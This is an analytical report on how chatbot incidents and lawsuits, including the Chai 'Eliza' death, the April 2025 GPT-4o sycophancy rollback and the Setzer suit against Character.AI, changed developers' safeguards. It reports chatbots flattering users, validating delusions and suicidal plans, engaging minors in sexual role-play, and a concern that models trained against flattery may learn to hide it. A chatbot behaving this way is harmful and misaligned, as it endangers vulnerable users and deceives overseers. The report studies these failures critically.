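# How public incidents and lawsuits change which chatbot conversations developers treat as high-stakes

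## What does it mean for a developer to treat a conversation as high-stakes?

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Most run on large language models, which learn from large collections of text to produce plausible continuations. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and Anthropic makes Claude, while smaller companies such as Character.AI and Chai offer companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or role-play. The same chatbot may help one person with a tax form and answer another who is thinking about suicide. Developers handle these conversations differently. For some kinds of conversation, they write extra rules, test the model before release, use software to monitor live exchanges, or exclude certain users.

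Since 2024, many of these decisions have come soon after a newspaper, a bereaved family or a court made a harm public. The timing suggests that the publicity prompted the change but does not prove it, because the company may already have been preparing the change. Judging such cases requires some agreement on terms and on what counts as a change.

### Contexts and incidents

A context is a recognisable kind of conversation, defined by its topic, user and use. The same teenager asking about algebra and talking about suicide would be in two different contexts. A high-stakes context is one for which a developer adopts special rules, tests, monitoring or limits because a bad response could cause serious harm. A dangerous context that every developer has overlooked is not yet high-stakes in this sense. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (OpenAI, 2025), for example, lists the subjects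 on which ChatGPT should take extra care with users aged 13 to 17, including suicide and self-harm, romantic role-play, dangerous substances, disordered eating, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

An incident is a publicly known harm or failure linked to a chatbot, whether or not anyone has proved that the chatbot caused it. A user's death, for example, becomes an incident on the day a newspaper connects it with a chatbot. Reactive identification means recognising a context as high-stakes only after harm in it has become public, as when a company adds a crisis message after the press reports a suicide. Anticipatory identification starts from analysis, research or usage data, before any public harm. Biology is the standard example. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI predicted that coming models could give novices meaningful help in creating biological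 threats, and it rejected the option to "wait and see" whether an attack occurred. It had already put early versions of its safeguards on models it judged to be below that level.

Developers consider risk to the company as well as risk to users. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI revises its written behaviour rules in response to public issues and feedback, along with problems found in internal testing, policy changes, and new products. Those rules, the *Model Spec* (2025), open with three company goals, including protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm". A lawsuit can therefore give the company a reason to change its rules even when it denies that its product did anything wrong.

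### The Belgian case of 2023

The first widely reported death linked to a chatbot came well before the cases that led to changes in ChatGPT and Character.AI. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre published *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023), an interview with the widow of a health researcher in his thirties, a father of two. The newspaper called the couple Claire and Pierre. Over about two years Pierre had become obsessed with climate change, set his doctorate aside and withdrawn from his family. In the last six weeks of his life he talked morning and evening with Eliza, a character on the Chai app.

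The newspaper's journalists saw the chat logs. Eliza's replies almost always went along with Pierre's reasoning and never contradicted him. Some imitated jealousy of his wife. He raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza would save humanity through artificial intelligence. He also disclosed suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot did not try to dissuade him, according to Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven*.

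Claire was convinced that Pierre would still be alive without Eliza, and a psychiatrist he had consulted from time to time agreed. Their view deserves weight, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot caused his death. Claire also told La Libre that Pierre had gone through a difficult period a year earlier, before he discovered the chatbot. She said she had urged him to go to an emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him. The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists the case under *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023). Its machine-generated explanation describes the death as a direct result of the chatbot's involvement, a stronger claim than the reporting can support.

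Chai's co-founder William Beauchamp told Vice, for *He Would Still Be Here* (2023), that the team had "worked around the clock" after hearing of the death, and that the app would now show helpful text beneath any exchange on an unsafe subject. Vice's reporters then tried the app, and it still produced very harmful material about suicide when they explicitly asked for it. Mathieu Michel, the Belgian state secretary for digitalisation, called the death "a grave precedent".

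The fix may not have lasted either. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, later required four companion-app companies to describe their practices between July and September 2025. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* lists Chai among three companies that did not direct users to help when they detected self-harm in users' messages. Two and a half years after the death, Chai's most visible response to it was missing from the service eSafety examined.

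### How developers set a chatbot's behaviour

Developers can give certain conversations special treatment at several points in building a chatbot. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the training sequence for ChatGPT. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests.) OpenAI starts with a base model that has already learned from a large body of text, then trains it on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. This step is called supervised fine-tuning. A developer worried about a particular context can add examples here, such as good replies to a person in distress.

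The next step is reinforcement learning. The model generates responses to a prompt, the developer's scoring system rates them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The ratings combine several reward signals, which measure whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the written rules, and whether users like it. How the developer weights these signals matters as much as which signals it uses.

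Suppose a frank reply to an unhappy user scores 0.9 for safety and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If safety carries 70 per cent of the weight, the frank reply has the higher combined score, 0.75 to 0.62. If safety carries only 40 per cent, the flattering reply does, 0.74 to 0.60. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though nobody has removed the safety signal or told the model to flatter.

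Developers make such choices for commercial reasons as well as for safety. Chai built its model on GPT-J, a freely available model from the research group EleutherAI. Chai's other co-founder, Thomas Rianlan, told Vice that it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI. Chai itself had optimised the model to be "more emotional, fun and engaging". Anthropic uses the same technique for a different purpose when it rewards Claude for suitable replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm.

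Written behaviour rules guide this training but do not fully control it. In the Model Spec, OpenAI separates hard rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override, from defaults, which they can change. OpenAI describes the document as an "interface, not an implementation", meant mainly for human readers, and it usually sets out behaviour the company is aiming for up to three months ahead. The company acknowledges that its released models do not fully match the text. Training can lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach the opposite. It also cannot cover every situation, and a model that gives the right answers in training may behave differently in an unfamiliar conversation. A new rule on suicide is therefore good evidence of how OpenAI wants its models to respond, but weaker evidence of how they will respond to users.

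The system prompt is a set of instructions the model receives before a conversation starts. Anthropic uses it to guide Claude in sensitive conversations, and publishes the text. Developers can rewrite a system prompt without retraining the model, so it is the natural emergency measure. When an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model went wrong in April 2025, the company changed the system prompt first.

Other controls operate outside the model. Classifiers are programs that sort messages into categories during a conversation. Anthropic runs several at once, and can automatically add instructions to Claude's system prompt when one detects, for instance, an attempt to produce malware. A developer can also use routing, which automatically passes a conversation to a different model when the system detects a sensitive topic. Chai told eSafety that it did something similar, sending flagged messages to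 a model trained to reply that the text was inappropriate.

### Signs that a context has become high-stakes

Outsiders can rarely inspect reward signals or classifiers, so they have to judge from what companies publish and what users, reporters and regulators can observe. Some of these visible signs take a company little effort to produce, and others take a lot.

| Level | Sign | What the developer takes on |
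|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public statement | Acknowledges the problem, with no particular duty to act |
| 2 | Written rule | Sets out intended behaviour that others can compare with real replies |
| 3 | Tracked test | Measures the behaviour, without promising to act on a bad score |
| 4 | Launch-blocking test | Undertakes to hold back a model that fails |
| 5 | Routing, or monitoring with human review | Intervenes in live conversations and bears the cost of staff, errors and complaints |
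| 6 | Restriction or removal | Gives up a use, a group of users or a market |

Chai's founder told La Libre that his team was "working to improve the safety of the AI". That remark is at level 1. OpenAI's under-18 principles are at level 2, because anyone can prompt ChatGPT and compare its answer with the principles.

Levels 3 and 4 differ in what happens when a model fails a test, but they are hard to tell apart from outside because the same test can serve either purpose. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, explicitly bars deployment of a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. In biology, OpenAI says, this can mean delaying a release, limiting who may use the model or switching features off. An internal advisory group assesses the remaining risk, and company leaders decide whether it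 has been "sufficiently" minimised, so even a launch-blocking test depends on the judgment of the people applying it.

The biology safeguards also reach level 5. OpenAI's monitors cover every product that uses its most advanced models. If the filters flag a response as unsafe, the system blocks it and starts an automated review, and human reviewers step in when needed. OpenAI may then suspend the account and, in egregious cases, notify the police.

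Chub AI, another of the four companies that received notices from the Australian regulator, withdrew its service from Australia, which is level 6, the strongest sign on the scale. eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* shows that such notices carry the threat of civil penalties, so legal pressure can produce a level 6 response without a death or a lawsuit.

The levels measure a developer's commitment, not users' safety. Chai's routing counts as level 5, yet a person who disclosed thoughts of self-harm could receive a notice about inappropriate text and no pointer to help. A well-made level 2 rule, properly trained into the model, might have served that person better. Companies also don't move through the levels in order. Chai's 2023 crisis text, which appeared within weeks of the death, was a limited version of level 5, with automatic detection but no sign of human review.

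### OpenAI's review process before April 2025

The best available baseline is the account OpenAI published on 2 May 2025, days after it withdrew the faulty GPT-4o update. The company was describing itself while under criticism, but much of the account is probably reliable because it consists of admitted gaps, which companies seldom invent.

Before a release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff also talked with the new model in what the company informally called "vibe checks". OpenAI then ran safety evaluations to check whether the model met its safety bar. For its most advanced models, it examined whether the release could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. For those models and for risky new products, it also had people inside and outside the company try to break the safeguards (red teaming).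 Finally, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions, and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses, and patterns of use.

The launch-blocking safety tests dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, whom the model should refuse to help. That approach suits a request for weapon instructions, but it fits Pierre's six weeks with Eliza poorly, because the user was the person at risk and the trouble lay more in a long run of agreeable replies than in any one forbidden answer.

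OpenAI already tested answers to questions about suicide and health, which it called "high-stakes situations". That puts suicide at level 3 at least. It may have been at level 4, since OpenAI described these tests under the same heading as the ones that could block a launch, but its wording doesn't make clear whether a poor result on these would have done so. When OpenAI later announced that it was adding emotional reliance to its standard tests, it called its safety measures for suicide and self-harm "longstanding", which is consistent with the May 2025 account. Tests for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception were more clearly at level 3, because OpenAI used them more to track progress than to block a release.

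In the spring of 2025, OpenAI gave even lower priority to emotional reliance, meaning attachment to a chatbot at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It had researchers working on the problem, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI also wrote that deeply personal advice, a use of ChatGPT it had seen less of a year before, "wasn't a primary focus" at the time.

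## How did the GPT-4o rollback make excessive agreement a reason to stop a launch?

In the last week of April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that had cleared this review. Three days later it began rolling the update back. Complaints about absurd and alarming replies, rather than any known injury, forced the rollback. Even so, OpenAI then promised that problems with a model's personality could stop a release.

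### The update and the rollback

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. It expected the change to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. Users on Reddit and X were soon posting screenshots of extravagant praise, and VentureBeat (2025) described several of them. ChatGPT had described a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick as genius and suggested putting $30,000 into it. It praised the clarity and self-trust of a user who was pretending to have paranoid delusions. Another user described a reply as an "open endorsement" of ideas related to terrorism. Because these examples came from users' own posts, and at least one user was deliberately testing the model, they show what it could produce but not how often.

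OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X on Tuesday that all free users were back on the old version and that he hoped paying users would follow that day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

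The Sunday fix was only a stopgap. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) (a system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests) later noted that a system prompt affects replies less than further training does. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, similarly told Reddit users after the rollback that a system prompt was too blunt a tool for teaching a model to disagree gracefully.

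OpenAI published the first of its two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, late on 29 April. It attributed the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies to too much focus on short-term feedback. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025), in his own *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called this explanation "relatively thin" and thought it more notable that OpenAI had published one at all. Several journalists had already contacted him about the story.

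OpenAI's first account had described sycophancy mainly as a fault in ChatGPT's default personality that could make people uncomfortable or distressed. Its second account, published three days later on 2 May, was much longer and described sycophancy as a safety problem. OpenAI wrote that the update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It named mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as safety concerns.

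Public reaction very probably decided the timing of the rollback. OpenAI already had its test results and some testers' doubts when it chose to release the update, and the main new information it received over the weekend was the wider public's response. Outsiders cannot separate the effect of the viral screenshots from that of the private feedback sent through ChatGPT, but both came from users after release.

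Before the rollback, OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that Altman and other leaders had received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people describing incredible conversations with ChatGPT. Sycophancy was at level 2 on the scale of commitment at that point, with a written rule against it but no release test to enforce the rule.

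### How flattery could outscore candour

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of a person's earlier conversations. OpenAI often tests such changes separately, then merges them into one model and evaluates the result. Each of these changes had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Willison, commenting on OpenAI's longer account, was surprised that the company was apparently using these ratings this way for the first time, since it had collected them for a couple of years.

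OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, so rewarding their approval probably made the model more agreeable. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

A second invented example, with the same two kinds of reply as the earlier one, shows how harmless-looking changes can add up to this result. A user asks what ChatGPT thinks of a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval; a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. Let *w* be the weight of the primary signal, between 0 and 1, and let user approval carry the remaining 1 − *w*. The total rewards are then:

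- candid reply: 0.8*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*) = 0.4 + 0.4*w*
- flattering reply: 0.5*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*) = 0.9 − 0.4*w*

The two replies score the same when 0.8*w* = 0.5, or *w* = 0.625. The candid reply scores higher above that weight, and the flattering one scores higher below it. Suppose the primary signal starts with a weight of 0.72, and engineers have three changes ready, each of which would lower that weight by 0.04.

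| Changes combined | Weight of primary signal | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.688 | 0.612 |
| Any one | 0.68 | 0.672 | 0.628 |
| Any two | 0.64 | 0.656 | 0.644 |
| All three | 0.60 | 0.640 | 0.660 |

When an engineer tests any one or two of the changes, the candid answer still scores higher than the flattering one. With all three in place, the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher. Repeated over many prompts in training, even a lead that small can change a model's overall manner.

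The real system was certainly more complicated. OpenAI has not published how it weighted its signals, and they may not combine as a simple average. Jang also blamed giving too much weight to short-term feedback, but she spoke for OpenAI, so her account is not independent confirmation.

### Why the review let it through

The update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, so a model could become much more flattering without its scores falling.

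The A/B test gave relevant but misleading evidence, because the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were the same kind of data that OpenAI had just added to the training reward, so the company was partly checking the model with the measure that had helped to distort it. In the invented example, a test of user approval would score flattery at 0.9 and candour at 0.4, which would look like a large improvement.

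Some of the staff who tried the model by hand told OpenAI that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company gave more weight to the favourable test results and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI and the New York Times give different accounts of whether staff warned about sycophancy before the release. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns but lost the argument because users in the A/B test kept coming back. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of the same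 investigation, adds that the team had tried a version labelled "HH" internally, found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it to prioritise engagement.

These accounts agree that testers had doubts and that OpenAI gave more weight to user data. They disagree on whether the testers had named the problem, which affects the remedy. A sycophancy test would have identified the problem if testers had noticed only a vague change of tone. But if they had called the model sycophantic and managers released it anyway, the company already had that information, and managers might have overruled a test score too. A rule requiring them to stop the launch would then be the more useful reform. Employees may remember their warnings as clearer than they were, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in describing a gap in measurement rather than a choice in favour of engagement.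 But the Times drew on many interviews, and OpenAI itself concedes that it put the user data ahead of the testers' doubts.

In the May account, OpenAI also wrote that deeply personal advice now needed great care and would become a more meaningful part of its safety work. Sycophancy can occur in any conversation, but personal advice was the context in which OpenAI now considered it dangerous.

### What became of the promises

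OpenAI's main promise on 2 May 2025 was to treat behaviour issues (hallucination, deception, reliability and personality) as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to stopping a release based on indirect measurements or testers' judgment, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process.

Three months later, OpenAI published results from a sycophancy test with GPT-5. It gave each model the same set of messages, chosen to resemble real traffic and draw out bad replies, and scored the answers for sycophancy, with lower scores being better. GPT-4o scored 0.145. The faster of the two main GPT-5 models scored 0.052, and the slower one, which reasons before it answers, scored 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the faster model gave sycophantic replies 69 per cent less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75 per cent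 less often to paying users.

This comparison used the most recent version of GPT-4o, not the faulty April update. So OpenAI had kept running a model that scored nearly three times as badly on the company's own test as the replacement it was preparing. According to The Decoder's summary of the Times investigation, the version OpenAI restored in April also had sycophancy problems.

The scores are limited evidence because OpenAI did not explain what 0.052 means in practice, and it gave the fall in sycophantic replies in real traffic only as a percentage, without saying how common they had been. It had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal during training. This directly addresses the April failure by giving candour more weight in the reward, but a model trained on one measure of flattery may learn to avoid only the flattery that the measure detects.

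Critics had expected this difficulty. In April, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, wrote that people were talking about GPT-4o because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". He expected flattery to become more skilful and harder to detect. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the GPT-5 card, welcomes the short-term improvement but argues that training against one visible misbehaviour will not work in the long run, because the model may learn to hide it. The published scores cannot settle this, because they would miss hidden flattery. The falls of 69 and 75 per cent in real traffic suggest that the improvement extended beyond the fixed test messages, though OpenAI called these figures preliminary and presumably used a similar definition of sycophancy.

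The sycophancy score is hard to find in OpenAI's system cards after GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published that November, does not include one, and neither does OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) have none among the baseline safety tests, which OpenAI runs on every new model. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has no heading for it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers an August update to ChatGPT's default models, where flattery would reach the most people, but its behaviour tests do not include one for sycophancy.

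OpenAI may still run the test privately, or count some sycophancy under a broader category such as misaligned behaviour. But outsiders can no longer compare the score from model to model, so they could not see whether sycophancy was gradually returning.

Related tests did become permanent. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's default model, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, to improve its responses to people in distress. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's baseline safety tests included tests for emotional reliance and mental health. These cover some of the worst outcomes of sycophancy, such as encouraging a delusion or an unhealthy attachment, but they might not catch a model that praised a ruinous business plan.

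It is less certain whether these tests can stop a launch. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations, GPT-5.1 Instant gave acceptable replies on emotional reliance 94.5% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the October version of GPT-5. On mental health, the rate fell from 94.4% to 88.3%. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 anyway, pointing out that it still did better than the August version of GPT-5 and saying it would keep investigating. In early measurements on real traffic, the new model seemed slightly better on mental health and slightly worse on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence.

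A similar case followed in August 2026. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its predecessor on self-harm in simulated long conversations (0.901 against 0.967), and the difference was statistically significant. OpenAI released that model too, after live experiments showed no increase in undesirable replies on self-harm.

Neither decision proves that OpenAI broke its promise, because a launch-blocking test can have a fixed pass mark, and a model can score below its predecessor but still pass. But neither card gives a pass mark for these tests, so readers cannot tell whether the models met a standard or managers decided that the decline was tolerable. The live data that reassured OpenAI in April 2025 measured whether users liked and used the model. In August 2026 the company instead counted bad replies, which is better evidence of safety, even if a small experiment can miss rare ones.

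OpenAI has since adopted tests that can explicitly block a model's use. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI introduced "blocking alignment evaluations" before making Astra widely available to its own staff as a coding agent, because the model could carry out cyberattacks and act without supervision. The method resembles what the company promised for personality in 2025, but it addresses harmful actions by an autonomous agent.

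OpenAI made several smaller promises in its two accounts, and some are easier to check.

| Promise | Later evidence | Can an outsider confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Let volunteers try some models before launch | OpenAI collected feedback on GPT-5.5 from nearly 200 early-access partners | Partly; partners may not resemble ordinary ChatGPT users |
| Broaden the automated tests | From GPT-5.4 Thinking on, OpenAI published results of trying new models on past conversations | Yes |
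| Give hands-on testers more say | The cards concentrate on scores and do not show how testers' doubts affected a decision | No |
| Explain the known limitations of smaller updates | The cards for GPT-5.1 and the August 2026 update list scores that fell | Yes, for those updates |
| Give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction | OpenAI has not published its reward weights | No |
| Let users choose between personalities | By January 2026 users could select a style and adjust its warmth | Yes |

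The broader automated tests address one weakness of the old review. OpenAI takes past conversations with an existing model, removes identifying details, and has the new model rewrite the last reply. Software then labels violations in the new replies. This lets the company estimate how the model would behave on ordinary traffic before anyone uses it. The method is limited for sycophancy because it changes only the last reply, and the user's earlier messages were responses to the old model. If a new model gradually led people into worse decisions, a single reply might not show it.

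### GPT-4o's return and retirement

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, a less sycophantic successor to GPT-4o, in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts that some users had grown attached to GPT-4o, which was well known for its complacent, people-pleasing style.

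The protest was awkward for OpenAI, which had concluded three months earlier that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly, because people may approve of replies that are bad for them. Now some paying customers were asking for the old model. When it announced GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI (2026) recalled that these customers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

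OpenAI had good reasons to listen. A chatbot can be warm without agreeing falsely, and someone using it to develop story ideas may reasonably want enthusiasm. Jang had said in April that some users found even the faulty version's outgoing, emoji-filled style creative and inspiring. Removing a model overnight can also hurt the people most attached to it, which is itself a safety concern.

The counterargument is that attachment may be a symptom of the problem. A person who depends on a flattering chatbot is likely to protest when it disappears, so a strong protest is poor evidence that the chatbot was good for them. The users who complained were also self-selected. They could tell OpenAI what they missed, but not how many others were better off with a more candid model.

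OpenAI tried to satisfy both concerns by separating warmth from agreement. It says the feedback about GPT-4o directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had improved personalities and let users choose a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust the levels of warmth and enthusiasm. These settings kept OpenAI's promise of more user control, but they left part of the decision about tone to the same users whose approval had misled the company in April.

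The two qualities may not be so easy to separate. GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI described as more conversational than its earlier chat model, scored slightly worse on emotional reliance than the October version of GPT-5. That single comparison cannot show that warmth caused the decline, because OpenAI had changed other things too, but it is consistent with a more likeable model also being easier to depend on.

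On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because the improvements to newer models were in place and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. If that figure covers all ChatGPT users, it includes free users, who may not have been able to select the model, so the share among those with access may be higher. Even 0.1 per cent is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users.

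OpenAI gave commercial and practical reasons for retiring GPT-4o and did not mention sycophancy or safety, although by then people suing the company had blamed the model's design for serious harm. Removing a product to prevent harm is the strongest sign on the scale of commitment, but because OpenAI gave other reasons, the retirement is weak evidence that it had come to consider the model too dangerous to offer. In the same announcement, OpenAI promised fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses" and repeated its aim of "treating adults like adults".

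Shortly before the deadline, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune, in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, that some users were making their own replacements for the model. A psychologist told the magazine that "feel-good hormones" made it hard to let go. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that GPT-4o remained available through the company's API, which lets outside developers build on its models. Anyone who recreated GPT-4o's companionship in their own program would lose the safeguards that OpenAI runs inside ChatGPT.

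## How did companion chatbots for teenagers go from a product to a restricted use?

Some users treated GPT-4o as a companion, though OpenAI had built it as a general assistant. Character.AI, by contrast, offered role-play and companionship from the start. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded the company in 2021 and opened its service to the public in 2022. Users talk to "characters" based on celebrities or fictional figures, or invented by other users. The app was rated for ages 12 and over until the summer of 2024. By the end of 2025, the company no longer let anyone under 18 chat freely with its characters.

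### Sewell Setzer's death and his mother's lawsuit

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. In her complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024), she blamed the app's role-play, her son's attachment to one character, and the design choices behind both.

According to Garcia, Sewell began using the app in April 2023, shortly after his 14th birthday, and talked mostly with *Game of Thrones* characters, especially Daenerys. Garcia alleges that several characters engaged him in sexual role-play although he had mentioned his age. She also alleges that after he disclosed suicidal thoughts, the Daenerys chatbot kept returning to the subject, and once told him that his doubts about a plan were no reason to stop. In his last conversation, he promised to "come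 home" to the character, and it urged him to do so.

Sewell wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without her. When his parents took his phone, he looked for old devices, and he paid for a subscription with his school snack money. He gave up basketball, slept badly and got into trouble at school. A therapist saw him five times in late 2023 and diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, without knowing he used the app. Five days before his death, his parents confiscated his phone again. He found it on the 28th and used it for that last conversation.

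These events fit Garcia's view that the app caused Sewell's decline. They also fit the possibility that he was becoming ill for other reasons and took refuge in the app, which then made him worse or failed to help. The chat logs cannot show how he would have fared without it. The logs are also incomplete, because users can rewrite a character's replies. Some replies in Sewell's chats were labeled "edited", and Garcia could not tell whether the originals had been milder or worse.

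Garcia argued that Character.AI had deliberately designed its software to seem human. Three dots appeared before a reply, as though someone were typing. Characters stammered, wrote "uhm" and often insisted that they were real people. Garcia listed changes the company could have made, such as dropping first-person pronouns and human-sounding voices, making its warnings more prominent, and keeping explicit material for adults. The last two would have left the product largely intact. Dropping first-person pronouns would have removed much of what the company offered, because a character that could not call itself "I" would hardly be capable of role-play.

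Garcia's side also tested the app. In June 2024 a tester registered as a 13-year-old and created a character with a written instruction never to kiss anyone. The character broke it after a few exchanges. Garcia took this as evidence that the company, and not the user, controls the characters. It also suggests that a written instruction would have been a weak safeguard if the company had relied on one. Garcia's side had an interest in the result and tested for only about two hours, so the tests cannot show how often such failures occurred.

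Character.AI offered its condolences and said it was adding safety features. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an order of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, summarises the defences raised in court. All the defendants argued that the constitutional protection of free speech barred the claims and that the app was not a "product" under product liability law. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app. In May 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest proceed. At that stage she had to assume that Garcia's factual claims were true, so her order does not confirm them.

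Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023, three months before Sewell. She had allegedly confided suicidal thoughts to a Character.AI chatbot based on a video-game character, while other chatbots drew her into sexually explicit conversations. Her family did not sue until September 2025, and her death was not a public incident for nearly two years, so the company had to answer publicly for Sewell's death first. The Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) reports that the company generally responds to such suits by saying it takes safety seriously and has set new limits for minors.

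### From a pop-up to a ban

Character.AI tightened its rules for minors in several steps. The last column places each one on the opening section's six-level scale of commitment.

| Date | Legal or public event | Change at Character.AI | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around July 2024 | No lawsuit yet | Age rating rises from 12+ to 17+ | 6, but easy to evade |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Crisis-line pop-up, stronger filtering, limits for minors | 5, with no sign of human review |
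| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue | Separate model for teenagers, reminders after an hour's use | 5, with part of 6 |
| By October 2025 | Garcia's case continues | Reports for parents on their children's use | A weak 5, since parents do the monitoring |
| October–November 2025 | More families sue; regulators and reporters ask questions | Daily time limit, then no open-ended chat for under-18s | 6 |

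The new age rating came too early to be a response to Garcia's suit. App Store reviewers under 17 complained that they could no longer get in, so it had some effect. The company may have changed the rating because it already knew about Sewell's death, or because of a $2.7 billion deal announced around the same time, on 2 August 2024, in which Google licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders.

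The October changes came on the day Garcia sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. The company could hardly have designed and built them in a day, so the work had probably begun earlier, and the lawsuit probably determined when the company announced it. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* describes the main change, a pop-up that directs users to a crisis line when the system detects keywords about suicide or self-harm. Sewell's earlier disclosures might well have triggered the pop-up, but his last messages, about going home to a fictional queen, probably would not have.

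Character.AI released its separate model for teenagers in December, days after two Texas families had sued on behalf of children aged 11 and 17. The families alleged that chatbots had encouraged self-harm, exposed a child to sexual content and suggested that killing parents could be a reasonable response to limits on screen time. The company told Axios that it had developed the model over the previous month (*Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit*, 2024). If so, the Texas suit cannot have prompted the work, though Garcia's may have. The company intended the model to steer teenagers away from sensitive or suggestive material. Dominic Perella, then interim chief executive, said that models for entertainment should be "fun to talk to", which helps explain why the company first tried to make companionship safer for teenagers instead of ending it.

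The parents in both lawsuits said they had not known their children used the app. Character.AI later added a parental insights tool, which helps only parents who know about the account. TechBriefly's *Character AI to end chatbot access for users under 18* (2025) lists the tool among the safeguards in place before the ban.

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, they could chat for up to two hours a day, and the company would gradually lower that limit. They would keep their old conversations and could still make images, videos and stories with characters. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company said that reporters and regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Pop-ups and filters respond to particular words or subjects. The company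 was now acting on the possibility that the conversation itself was the problem, which was much closer to Garcia's argument about attachment.

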